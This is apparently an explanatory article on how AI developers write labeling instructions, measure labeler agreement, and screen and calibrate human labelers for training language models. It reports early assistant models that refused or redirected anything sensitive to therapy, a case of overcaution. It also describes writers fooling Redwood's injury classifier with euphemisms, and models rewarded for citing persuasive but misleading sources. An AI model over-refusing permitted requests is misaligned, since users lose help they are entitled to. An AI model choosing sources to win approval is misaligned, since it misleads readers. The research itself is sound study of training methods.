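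Because each conversation continued from the worse response, it moved steadily in a harmful direction. As a side effect, the data contained few examples of a model responding well to a dangerous request after the first turn. The labels showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on what a good response would be, and a flat "I can't answer that" was enough to score well.

The project's early models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, the models recommended therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues had hoped for something closer to a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it.

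The wording was probably not the only cause. Refusing is easier to learn than helping, so training can improve harmlessness scores quickly while helpfulness lags. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, without collecting new harmlessness labels. Anthropic's expanded instructions may also have contributed, since they praised humility and said the assistant should encourage people to seek expert advice on important or sensitive questions.

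Anthropic had tried the reverse question in early versions of the experiment, asking crowdworkers to provoke harmful behavior but choose the *least* harmful response. Some found this confusing and made mistakes. The researchers still planned to collect the best available responses in future, with clearer instructions that addressed the conflict between the two aims.

### Redwood's trouble with the word "injury"

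Redwood Research chose a goal that looked much easier to define. Its classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced a new injury to a character in a story. The team picked this task partly so that people without special training could recognize a failure. According to Redwood's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the classifier fell short of the team's aim.

Fiction can imply in many ways that someone is hurt. In one passage from Redwood's project, a character reaches the afterlife and sees her mother, and the next sentence adds that her father is there smiling at her. That sentence mentions no injury, but it implies that her father has died. Redwood's team initially thought the exact definition of injury mattered little for the experiment. They later wanted a clearer one that wouldn't require a model to understand thousands of ways an injury can happen.

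Labelers could mark a passage "injurious", "non-injurious" or "Unsure". Redwood counted "Unsure" as injurious to keep the classifier conservative, but this also trained the classifier to treat doubtful passages as injurious. Because of a misunderstanding with the vendor, labelers did not have the "Unsure" option for a test set of about 100,000 passages, so the training and test labels followed slightly different procedures.

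The figures in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* suggest that people applied the definition unevenly. Writers trying to fool the classifier could submit a passage only if they believed it was injurious, but labelers classed just 46% of the 1,492 passages written by hand for training as injurious, and 62% of the 4,904 written with software help. Some writers may have submitted weak passages to save time. But the classifier already caught the obvious injuries, so writers had to look for cases where the definition was least clear. The researchers noticed that writers tended to produce borderline examples, particularly against the stronger classifiers. A definition that works for ordinary text can therefore fail on the examples this kind of training depends on.

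### Published specifications and task rubrics

AI companies now publish much longer definitions of the behavior they want. OpenAI released its Model Spec in May 2024 and a greatly expanded version in February 2025. It explains whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict, and includes sample requests with better and worse responses. OpenAI planned from the start to use it as guidance for labelers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains its reasons more and relies less on fixed rules, much as the company did with its crowdworkers in 2022. But Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, which uses it to generate training data and rank responses.

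Readers may apply a specification differently even if it is long. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values and gave these requests to twelve models. OpenAI's models violated the company's Model Spec far more often than usual on the requests where the twelve models' responses differed most. Three AI models judged whether responses complied with the Model Spec, and they agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the same passages differently.

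Rubrics narrow what a grader has to judge by giving each task its own checklist. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 conversations, such as whether a response recommends emergency care when the symptoms call for it. A grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the points add up to a score. When OpenAI checked a sample of these decisions, its model grader matched physicians about as well as they matched one another. This supports using a model as the grader, but it does not show that physicians agree with one another more when they use a rubric.

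## Measuring agreement between labelers and researchers

Without an answer key, researchers can still check whether people give the same answers. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two people make the same choice. Most of the teams described so far published one. The rates are hard to compare because some tasks offered two options and others four, and because the teams treated ties differently. Even when the rate is high, people may be agreeing because they use the same shortcut.

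### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose at random between two summaries agree half the time. If they choose at random among four, they agree a quarter of the time. An agreement rate of 50% is therefore worthless in the first case and respectable in the second. Chance-corrected agreement, usually called kappa, puts both on one scale:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

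A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by guessing, and 1 means they always agree. In 2019, pairs of OpenAI's labelers picked the same one of four story continuations 38% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.17. In 2020, labelers and researchers picked the same one of two summaries 77% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54. Kappa was about three times as high in 2020, although the raw agreement rate was only about twice as high.

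Both calculations assume that a person who guesses picks each option equally often. This is reasonable for comparisons, where a summary's position on the screen is unrelated to its quality. The assumption fails when one answer is much more common than the other. Redwood's labelers decided whether passages of fiction contained a new injury, and only about 2.4% of the roughly 100,000 ordinary test passages did. Someone who always answered "no" without reading would match a careful colleague on almost 98% of them.

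In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, two labelers disagreed on 391 passages and agreed on the other 99.6%. Two people who each answered "yes" at random on 2.4% of the passages would agree 95.2% of the time, so the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.92. The labelers did agree closely, but a raw agreement rate above 95% would not by itself be evidence of that.

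The labelers disagreed on 10.2% of the passages that people had written to fool the classifier. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.80 if half of those passages contained an injury, but only 0.43 if 90% did.

### The published figures

The table shows each agreement rate with its margin of error, where the team gave one, and the kappa in parentheses. The kappas use a chance rate of 25% for four options and 50% for two.

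| Project | Options | Researchers with each other | Researchers with labelers | Labelers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive story continuations | 4 | 62 ± 5% (0.49) | 44 ± 5% (0.25) | 38 ± 2% (0.17) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | 61 ± 5% (0.48) | 38 ± 5% (0.17) | 46 ± 2% (0.28) |
| OpenAI's 2020 summaries, pairs from one early model | 2 | 73 ± 4% (0.46) | 77 ± 2% (0.54) | 69 ± 2% (0.37) |
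| OpenAI's 2020 summaries, all training data | 2 | – | 73 ± 3% (0.46) | 72% (0.44) |
| WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues | 2, or a tie | – | 74% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues, labelers who produced training data | 2 | – | – | 72.6 ± 1.5% (0.45) |
| InstructGPT, labelers who did not | 2 | – | – | 77.3 ± 1.3% (0.55) |
| Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues | 2 | – | About 63% (0.26) | – |

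The 2019 paper describes two of these figures, 38% and 46%, inconsistently. Its main text gives them as the rates at which researchers agreed with labelers, but a table in its appendix gives them as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The appendix is probably right. Five labelers and two researchers answered each of the 100 questions behind these estimates, which makes ten pairs of labelers per question but only one pair of researchers. The rate among labelers should therefore have a smaller margin of error, as 38% and 46% do.

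The most important change between 2019 and 2020 was that labelers came to agree with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. On the 2019 summaries, researchers had agreed with each other far more often than with labelers. In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, with overlapping margins of error. Since the researchers disagreed among themselves on about a quarter of the pairs, nobody could have matched all of them much more often.

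Part of the improvement comes from switching from four options to two. Picking the best of four is harder than picking the better of two, even after the correction for chance, because another option is usually almost as good as the best. If quality and labelers' errors both follow bell curves and agreement is weak, the same skill gives a kappa about a quarter lower with four options than with two. Adjusting for this raises the 2019 figure for researchers and labelers on summaries from 0.17 to about 0.23, which is still no more than half of either 2020 figure.

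How ties are handled also affects agreement rates. The 2020 team left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. Nakano and colleagues kept them and counted a tie against a clear choice as half an agreement. This raises chance agreement slightly above 50%. For example, two people who answer at random, each choosing "equally good" a fifth of the time, would score 52% on average. Bai and colleagues removed comparisons where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement.

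Anthropic's 63% is still the lowest of the two-option figures. It rests on about 320 comparisons, so its standard error from sampling alone is nearly 3 points. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model predicted crowdworkers' choices several points less accurately on this sample than on the full test set. Even allowing generously for both problems, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers probably agreed less than their counterparts at OpenAI, as would be expected given the Anthropic project's open criteria.

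InstructGPT's figures are harder to explain, because labelers who had not taken OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other more often (77.3%) than those who had. Both groups came from the same vendors, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The test was meant to find people sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, but these qualities don't necessarily make people agree. The unscreened labelers may also have judged easier pairs.

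### How the material changes the rate

Agreement between labelers and researchers can depend as much on the difficulty of the comparison as on the labeler's skill. In 2020, it ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labelers compared two summaries from the same fully trained policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient labelers compared a model's summary with a human-written one. Researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs and about 65% on the hardest.

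Training on human feedback makes summaries harder to compare, because a policy that has learned what labelers like tends to produce summaries of similar quality. When labelers compared two summaries from a model that had only imitated human writing, they agreed 71% of the time. For a model of the same size trained on human feedback, they agreed 60% of the time, plus or minus 6 points. A falling agreement rate may therefore mean either that labelers have become careless or that the model has improved and its summaries are harder to rank.

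Poor source material also lowers agreement. In the book project, labelers judged summaries of passages that were themselves model-written summaries. Wu and colleagues found that the same labelers, following the same instructions, agreed less when they considered these passages less coherent.

Researchers have no settled standard for what counts as good agreement. Ouyang and colleagues called their rates "quite high" given the complexity of the task, and their lower figure corresponds to a kappa of 0.45. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a kappa of 0.49 on one measure and describes the overall agreement as "poor to fair". In that project, Anthropic paid people to attack its models by trying to make them say something bad. Three reviewers then rated the attack's success in each of 1,000 conversations on a five-point scale.

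The reviewers and the attacker had a kappa of 0.32, calculated with a version of the measure for more than two people. Much of their disagreement was about degree. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Attackers knew what they had been trying to get the model to say, so they may have judged success by a different standard from someone who read the conversation without that knowledge.

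### What a majority of three adds

The agreement rate also gives an estimate of how much a majority vote should help. Suppose every comparison has a better summary, and each labeler picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The 2020 labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data, which gives p ≈ 0.83. If three of them vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

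majority right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

If a researcher and a single labeler are each right 83% of the time, they will agree 72% of the time. A majority vote of labelers that is right 92% of the time will agree with the researcher more often, because both are right or both are wrong 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 78% of the time. OpenAI tested this on training comparisons that enough labelers had judged, and using the majority vote raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, very close to the prediction.

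The result is also evidence against a more pessimistic explanation, in which 44% of the pairs have an obvious winner and the rest are so close that everyone picks at random. Two people would again agree 72% of the time, but the majority of three random picks is also random, so voting would bring labelers no closer to the researchers. The observed increase in agreement suggests that many disagreements were individual slips on pairs where most people leaned the same way, but it does not show that this shared leaning was correct.

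OpenAI nevertheless usually bought one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. This gives more information for the same number of labels. A label that is right 83% of the time provides about 0.35 bits of information about which summary is better. Three such labels on different comparisons provide about 1.04 bits in total, while the majority vote of three labels on one comparison provides 0.61. A reward model has to learn a general pattern, so it gains more from new posts and summaries than from more labels on the same ones, provided the labelers' mistakes are random.

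Training a preference model partly averages labelers' judgments. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's largest preference model, which was trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

Unlike an error in the training set, an error in the test set distorts the score that researchers report. Redwood used one labeler per passage for 89% of its training set but two for every test passage, with a more trusted auditor to settle disagreements.

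### Agreement without accuracy

If labelers and researchers are looking for the same answer and make random, independent mistakes, the kappa between the two groups should be about the geometric mean of the kappas within them (the square root of their product). Careful but error-prone labelers would then agree with the researchers more often than with each other, because the researchers make fewer mistakes.

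The 2019 story continuations fit this pattern. The kappa was 0.17 among labelers and 0.49 among researchers, which gives an expected kappa of 0.29 between the groups, or an agreement rate of 47%. The observed rate was 44%, within the margin of error.

The same calculation predicts that researchers and labelers would agree on the summaries 52% of the time, but they agreed only 38% of the time, well outside the 5-point margin. The suspected shortcut of rewarding copied sentences would produce such a gap, while random carelessness would not. This evidence depends on the appendix table being right. If the main text's version is correct, the summaries fit the random pattern almost exactly.

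Labelers agreed with each other more often on summaries (46%) than on story continuations (38%), but their labels for summaries were further from what the researchers wanted. A vendor that measured only agreement between labelers would have ranked the two tasks in the wrong order.

Agreement among researchers can mislead in the same way. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Their judgments were not independent, so we can't use the formula above to infer that each researcher was right 97% of the time. A researcher might change a vote because a colleague pointed out a swapped name, which makes the label more accurate, or give way to a more senior or more stubborn colleague, which only makes the labels more uniform. Both changes raise the agreement rate equally.

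A third possibility is that discussion settles a convention, such as how much a small invented detail should count against a summary. Neither side was wrong beforehand, but the labels become more consistent and give the reward model a clearer target. The 95% figure covers only comparisons that had already been discussed. To tell these effects apart, researchers could judge new pairs separately after a discussion. Higher agreement on the new pairs would show that they had learned a common standard, while a rise only on the discussed pairs would suggest persuasion. Planting errors with known answers would then show whether the common standard had also made them more accurate.

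Teams can also raise agreement by asking labelers an easier question. Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT's labelers to decide whether a claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source that the model had quoted, rather than to research whether it was true. The researchers expected this to reduce disagreement, because it is much easier to write an unambiguous procedure for checking support than for checking truth.

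Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that this gain had a drawback. Rewarding a model for claims that look well supported encourages it to pick the sources labelers will find most convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Two labelers could then agree that a source supports a claim while both are misled about the subject.

### When disagreement is information

So far, disagreement has counted as error. Many researchers object that people may disagree because they know different things or because a response affects them differently. Suppose a chatbot tells a wheelchair user that it is inspiring to see them out shopping. Seven of ten labelers find the remark kind, and the other three, who are disabled, find it patronizing. Collecting more votes would only make it more certain that the majority label overrides the judgment of the disabled labelers.

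*DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms in language models, offers some evidence for this view. Its raters agreed closely on which disability a prompt concerned, but their average kappa was only 0.31 when they judged whether a model's response was harmful or safe, and 0.09 for responses involving pity. The prompt categories each rater considered most harmful matched that rater's own experience of disability, which random error would not explain.

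Recording only the majority's choice discards the seven-to-three split, which the model's developers might want to know about. Training the reward model on all ten votes preserves part of this information. Under the loss described earlier, the reward model would learn to give the popular response a 70% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score about 0.85 points higher. But the same gap could also mean that all ten people were mildly unsure, and the reward model can't distinguish the two cases. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward the higher score, so the policy still learns to make the remark that three people disliked.

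The main argument against preserving every vote is that some disagreement doesn't reflect stable opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that harm ratings of the same dangerous content could differ by 100 points when the prompt was reworded. They concluded that people had reacted to the wording rather than the potential harm. They also noted that someone rating technical text about nuclear reactors or software exploits may not know enough to have a real opinion.

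Other disagreements come from the rating scale. The four raters in *DisaBench* had median harmfulness ratings ranging from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), raters agreed well on how harmful responses were, with a chance-corrected score of 0.80. More than half of the disagreements about one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were over whether to record a response as a refusal or as "not at all harmful", a choice that didn't involve the raters' values.

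Both sides describe real cases, and asking labelers again can often distinguish them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving labelers pairs of equivalent prompts and checking whether their ratings stay the same. A rating is probably a considered view if it stays the same and other people with similar experience share it, but not if it changes with the wording, even if the labeler gave it carefully. Neither check is possible with a single label per item, which was the usual choice in 2020.

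### How often experts agree

Recent agreement figures for expert graders vary even more than those for the early labelers, so hiring better-qualified people does not necessarily solve the problem. *GDPval* (2025) compares work by AI models and professionals on tasks from many occupations. Its graders worked in the relevant occupation, did not know who had produced each piece of work, and spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, about the same as the rates among OpenAI's contractors in 2020 and 2022, who compared much simpler pieces of text.

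Experts' scores can also differ widely. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics before scoring answers to business questions, and only 46.7% of their pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other. The rubrics had 10.7 items on average, but two graders' rubrics for the same question typically differed by 3.6 items in length, so the graders were not checking the same things.

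In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts reviewed 75 add-on "skills" for AI agents that do medical research. They gave the same overall rank to 37.3% of the skills, with a kappa of 0.27. Their scores for one skill differed by 50.6 points, but their ranks were within one level of each other for three quarters of the skills. *MedSkillAudit* attributes the low agreement partly to the task's subjectivity and partly to the lack of shared reference examples before scoring began. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had used discussion and practice comparisons to set a shared standard with their labelers.

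At the other extreme, the expert raters in *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks published in November, agreed 99.8% of the time. They decided whether a piece of work met specific criteria, such as containing a correctly computed value or following a formatting rule. Chance agreement would have been 57.6%, so the kappa is above 0.99. The researchers had selected factual and structural requirements with definite answers, so the higher agreement doesn't mean these experts were better judges than *GDPval*'s.

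An experiment on code reviews supports this explanation, because the kind of rater stayed the same while the question changed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's contractors compared critiques of computer programs. They often disagreed about which critique was better overall when the programs came from real use, but agreed significantly more when someone had deliberately inserted a bug and the contractors had a description of it. Of the qualities they rated, they agreed most on whether a critique mentioned that bug.

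Specific criteria still leave some room for dispute. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two separate groups of physicians checked AI responses to 250 medical cases against detailed rubrics. They agreed substantially but unevenly. The responses that were hard to judge were often broadly sensible but left something unstated, such as when a patient should go to an emergency room or which drugs to avoid. Two physicians could hold the same medical view of such a response and still differ over whether an implied warning meets the criterion.

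## Screening, training and monitoring labelers

Researchers can tell from a low agreement rate that something is wrong, but not whether to retrain a labeler, replace them or rewrite the question. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic tried four different ways of finding good labelers and keeping their standards consistent. In 2019, OpenAI left nearly all of this to its vendor, Scale AI. Its researchers took over the work in 2020, and for InstructGPT they added an entrance test. Anthropic mostly judged its crowdworkers by how well they wrote.

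### Gold items and the vendor's checks in 2019

Scale AI first taught the task to a small number of labelers it already trusted. These labelers worked from the researchers' written description and judged many outputs of the original model. When several of them chose the same answer to a question, Scale AI kept that question as a gold item. It then mixed gold items into its freelancers' work and kept a running estimate of each person's performance on them. The estimate also affected how often a freelancer received a gold item instead of a real question. Scale AI removed freelancers who did badly, and it sometimes also checked quality against a few labels from the researchers.

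A simplified version of such an estimate shows that gold items detect guessing much faster than they detect a shortcut that often gives the right answer. Suppose a careful labeler matches 80% of gold items, while someone guessing among four options matches 25%. A wrong answer is then 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75 times as likely to come from the guesser, and a right answer is 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31 times as likely. If the odds that a person is guessing start even and are multiplied by the matching ratio after each answer, they reach 20 to 1 for a real guesser after four or five gold items on average. If the person instead follows a shortcut that happens to match 65% of gold items, the ratios are 1.75 and 0.81, and reaching the same odds takes about 50 items.

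The 2019 gold items had two further weaknesses. They all came from the original model, so as training changed the policy's writing, freelancers could start to tell gold items from real questions. A freelancer who noticed could have worked carefully only on the gold items. The trusted answers also came from Scale AI's labelers rather than the researchers. If those labelers tended to choose copied summaries, the checks would have favored freelancers who did the same and penalized those who didn't. Nobody has published what the trusted labelers chose, so this is only a possible explanation for why the checks missed the copying.

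Ziegler and colleagues noted that customers do not see how many answers go into testing labelers, or how many labels the vendor throws away. For a short training run, these unseen answers and labels could easily outnumber the labels the customer used. This overhead was modest for the team's longer runs, and a vendor can spread it across tasks by moving reliable labelers from one to the next.

### OpenAI's procedure in 2020

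The next project brought this work in-house. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a "hands-on relationship" with their labelers, and after drafting instructions they followed four steps, which became stricter as the project went on:

1. New labelers completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers.
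2. Labelers then worked through large batches of comparisons and marked how confident they were in each choice.
3. About 10–20% of each person's questions came from a pool that other labelers also answered. The researchers used these to estimate quality, and showed labelers the cases where they had disagreed with others.
4. The researchers occasionally did the same comparisons themselves and measured each labeler's agreement with them.

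Labelers could also ask questions in a shared chat room, where they discussed hard comparisons with one another. The researchers held office hours and sometimes went over disagreements with a labeler on a video call. They kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the weakest.

In 2019, a missed gold item helped Scale AI decide whether to drop a freelancer, but the freelancer learned nothing from it. The most important change in OpenAI's training was that labelers who missed a comparison learned why and could judge the next one differently. This is labeler calibration, which uses feedback and discussion to bring a person's judgments into line with the researchers'. It suits a task like summarization, where many disagreements come from weighing faults differently rather than carelessness.

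Calibration also makes the researchers' taste the standard, including any mistakes they share. Stiennon and colleagues thought this was acceptable for summaries, since people largely agree on what makes a summary good. They wrote that for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' labels are probably not the right standard, and people affected by the model should help define good behavior and work as labelers.

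The fourth step also produced a confidence threshold for each labeler. Some people mark a strong preference whenever they lean slightly one way, while others do so only when one summary is clearly better. The researchers therefore looked for the level of confidence above which each labeler's choices should match theirs 80% of the time on average. For a bold labeler, only the most extreme answers might qualify, while a cautious labeler's mild preferences might be enough. The researchers chose between reward models using comparisons that met these thresholds, so that careless or doubtful labels would not determine the choice. They kept the less confident labels in training, where including them still helped.

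Labelers came to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. It is hard to say which step led to this, because OpenAI had also dropped online collection, cut the options from four to two and begun paying by the hour. The procedure as a whole clearly produced labels closer to what the researchers wanted, but the results don't show whether individual steps, such as the video calls, were worth the time.

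### Labeler drift

The standards of even a well-trained labeling team can change gradually, which is called labeler drift. New people bring their own habits, and someone who has read thousands of summaries may become stricter about a fault they used to forgive. Drift can lower agreement with the researchers and distort comparisons between models. If labelers grow stricter about invented details halfway through a project, a model tested earlier will look better than it should next to one tested later.

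In 2020, OpenAI checked whether labelers' standards were changing by including the same kind of comparison in most batches. Each comparison paired a human-written summary with one from a model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. Training the policy didn't change either source, so if labelers began preferring the human-written summary more or less often, their standards had probably changed. The researchers found that the rate stayed fairly constant. The check took little extra work because the same comparisons also trained the reward model, making up about a third of the final training data.

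Such a check can catch only fairly large changes. If two batches each contain 500 of these pairs, their preference rates can easily differ by six percentage points by chance. A change that affects both kinds of summary equally, such as less tolerance for slang, would not show up. The team also replaced the imitating model several times, and rates measured with different versions are not directly comparable.

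At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues believed that the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project. They warned that this complicates their evidence for updating models weekly on fresh labels, since either better models or better workers might explain an improvement in later data. They also found smaller gaps between some models than in an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but suggested that crowdworkers' expectations might also have risen, since most had recently been talking to better models. Even careful labelers' standards can therefore shift as models improve.

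### InstructGPT's entrance test

Because some of the material in the InstructGPT project involved violence, sex or politics, OpenAI tested how candidates handled sensitive text as well as how they judged quality. The test had four parts:

| What OpenAI tested | What candidates did | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing sensitive text | Flagged prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings | 75% agreement with the researchers |
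| Judging quality | Ranked several model responses to the same prompt | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Writing about sensitive subjects | Answered prompts that needed a nuanced response | Average grade of 6 out of 7 from the researchers |
| Knowledge of different groups | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | None |

OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it instead used the last question to ask candidates what they knew, and tried to assemble a team that together covered a broad range. The researchers chose labelers from anonymized results and treated the cutoffs as guides.

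The first test fits poorly with the aim of serving different groups because it compared candidates' answers with the researchers' answers. A candidate who recognized an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost credit for a correct answer. Candidates could get credit for such knowledge only on the last question, which relied on what they said about themselves.

A 75% cutoff is also hard to apply precisely. If the ranking test had 100 comparisons, someone who would agree with the researchers 73% of the time in the long run would have a 37% chance of scoring 75 or more, and someone who would agree 78% of the time would have a 20% chance of scoring below 75. A test of this length would reliably remove people who guess, but whether borderline candidates pass would depend partly on luck. This is a good reason to treat the cutoffs as soft and to keep checking people after hiring them.

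A screening test can select only from the people a vendor or platform supplies. Most of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a voluntary survey came from the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters were under 35. The 2020 labelers who answered a similar survey were also mostly American or Filipino. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of labelers small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few people working full-time.

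### Anthropic's checks on writing

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote half of every conversation with the model, so the researchers could evaluate their writing as well as their labels. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the model's replies. They checked the writing and did not filter workers by agreement, because reading a few conversations was easier than deciding whether someone had made the right choice between two responses.

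Anthropic started with workers in the United States who held Amazon Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. When the researchers tried the site's general and international workers, spot-checks suggested considerably lower quality, though they did not study this systematically. Next they identified the most active workers, roughly 20 of whom produced about 80% of the data, and read their conversations for sophistication and variety. Those who did well went on a "select" list and kept working throughout the project. The researchers banned a few people for very poor work, and vetted workers from Upwork in a similarly light way.

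Checking the busiest people first saved a lot of effort. Anthropic's main datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons. If the 20 busiest workers' 80% share held throughout, each made about 6,500 comparisons on average, and one bad hire among them would have done more damage than dozens of bad occasional workers. The weakness of this approach is that the researchers looked closely at people only after they had contributed a lot, so work in the first part of the project went largely unchecked.

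The guess that better writers also judge replies better remains untested. Checking workers' writing helped directly with the prompt-writing half of the job, since varied and thoughtful prompts make better training data whichever reply the worker then prefers. But someone can hold a lively conversation and still choose a reply that only sounds knowledgeable. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers less often than OpenAI's labelers agreed with theirs. This doesn't support the guess, but it doesn't refute it either, because Anthropic also gave its workers much looser criteria, which may explain the lower agreement. A fair test would compare how often the better and worse writers among Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers.

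### Matching the check to the work

Other projects needed skills that a comparison test would not reveal. WebGPT's labelers had to research questions as well as judge answers, so Nakano and colleagues built a graphical version of the model's text-only browser for them to use. When comparing answers, labelers could also record more detailed judgments, but only their overall verdict was used for training. Recording intermediate judgments gives a reviewer more to examine than a verdict alone, and makes it harder for labelers to skip straight to the verdict.

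In the book project, a second labeler often reviewed the first one's work, which left the researchers with less to check. Because each summary was built from summaries of smaller parts, someone who doubted a claim could trace it to the original passage. Wu and colleagues describe this as a way to find a model's errors, but a reviewer could also use it to check a labeler's work without reading the whole novel.

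Redwood needed people who could deceive its injury classifier. According to its vendor, Surge AI, the best people had a background in creative writing, understood enough about AI to see the point of the task, and were patient enough to keep attacking the model. Euphemisms and double negatives didn't fool the classifier. Labelers succeeded by stating what a character must do to avoid being crushed and then saying only that time ran out, or by describing blood as "wine-colored wetness". Surge AI gives no figures to support its view of which skills mattered, and its account promotes its own service, but the examples make the claim plausible.

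These writers received feedback from the classifier instead of a researcher. It scored each passage as they worked, and they had to bring the score below 5%. They quickly learned what fooled the classifier, but not whether a reader would agree that the passage described an injury. Redwood also set a minimum severity for the violence, which a classifier's score cannot enforce. Because the writers got feedback on only one of the two requirements, they may have written more of the borderline passages that Redwood's labelers later had trouble classifying.

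### What InstructGPT's unscreened labelers showed

OpenAI hired a second group of labelers for InstructGPT from the same vendors as the first, but did not give them a screening test or train the model on their work. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the labelers whose work was used to train it.

This is evidence that the model had not merely learned the preferences of 40 particular people. In a second experiment, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of people in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of people in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Since guessing would give 50%, about seven eighths of the reward models' improvement over guessing carried over to new people.

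The held-out group is much weaker evidence that the screening was worthwhile. Its members only judged finished models, and InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that even careless labelers could have noticed. The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. If a tenth of a group's answers were random, that rate would fall only to 81.5%. OpenAI also screened for the ability to recognize and handle sensitive material, which an overall preference rate based mostly on ordinary requests hardly measures. Both groups came from the same vendors, so their agreement does not show that the wider public would share their preferences. To learn what the screening contributed, OpenAI would have had to train a second reward model on the same number of labels from unscreened people and compare the two.

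Nakano and colleagues worried that labelers trained on their detailed criteria might not judge answers as ordinary readers would. So when they compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers on Reddit, they hired new contractors, gave them minimal instructions and removed the model's citations. The new contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The researchers still put more weight on their trained labelers' judgments, because the minimal instructions made it harder to know what the new contractors were rewarding. Even so, an untrained group can reveal that a project's standards have become peculiar.

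Dismissing labelers who agree with researchers less often may not improve a reward model. In their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of such workers, and their reward model did not improve. But all of these workers had already passed the paid training, so we can infer little from this result about what would happen without any screening.

### A screening experiment on Mechanical Turk

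The most direct evidence comes from outside the AI companies. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2023), Zhang, Mille and colleagues tried to find reliable judges of summaries among 200 Mechanical Turk workers. All were in the United States, had completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%.

The workers studied examples, explained the instructions in their own words, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries. The last document contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and give particular answers. Sixty-two workers failed it despite nearly perfect approval ratings. Only 26 passed the check and made no more than one mistake. The researchers then invited these 26 to do an hour of further rating to find out who could keep going. Twelve finished. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 per qualified worker.

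Eight of the 12 then completed a new task, rating how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. The researchers gave the same task to 276 unscreened workers and to eight from CloudResearch, a company that recruits workers for researchers. They also tried to improve the unscreened workers' ratings with a statistical filter that estimates who is reliable. The table shows how closely the workers in each group agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and works for any number of people.

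| Workers | Agreement (alpha) | Tasks covered, out of 30 | Average number of workers per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscreened | 0.080 | 30 | 20 |
| Unscreened, after a mild filter | 0.380 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Unscreened, after a strict filter | 0.754 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Screened in advance | 0.534 | 30 | 8 |
| CloudResearch | 0.513 | 30 | 8 |

The unscreened ratings were close to worthless, and filtering them afterward did little to fix them. Removing people who had worked too fast or done fewer than three tasks made almost no difference. The strict filter produced high agreement only by discarding more than 90% of the workers, which left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings. The results strongly favor checking people before they start, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from selection and how much from teaching, because the people who passed had also studied the examples and practiced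 for an hour.

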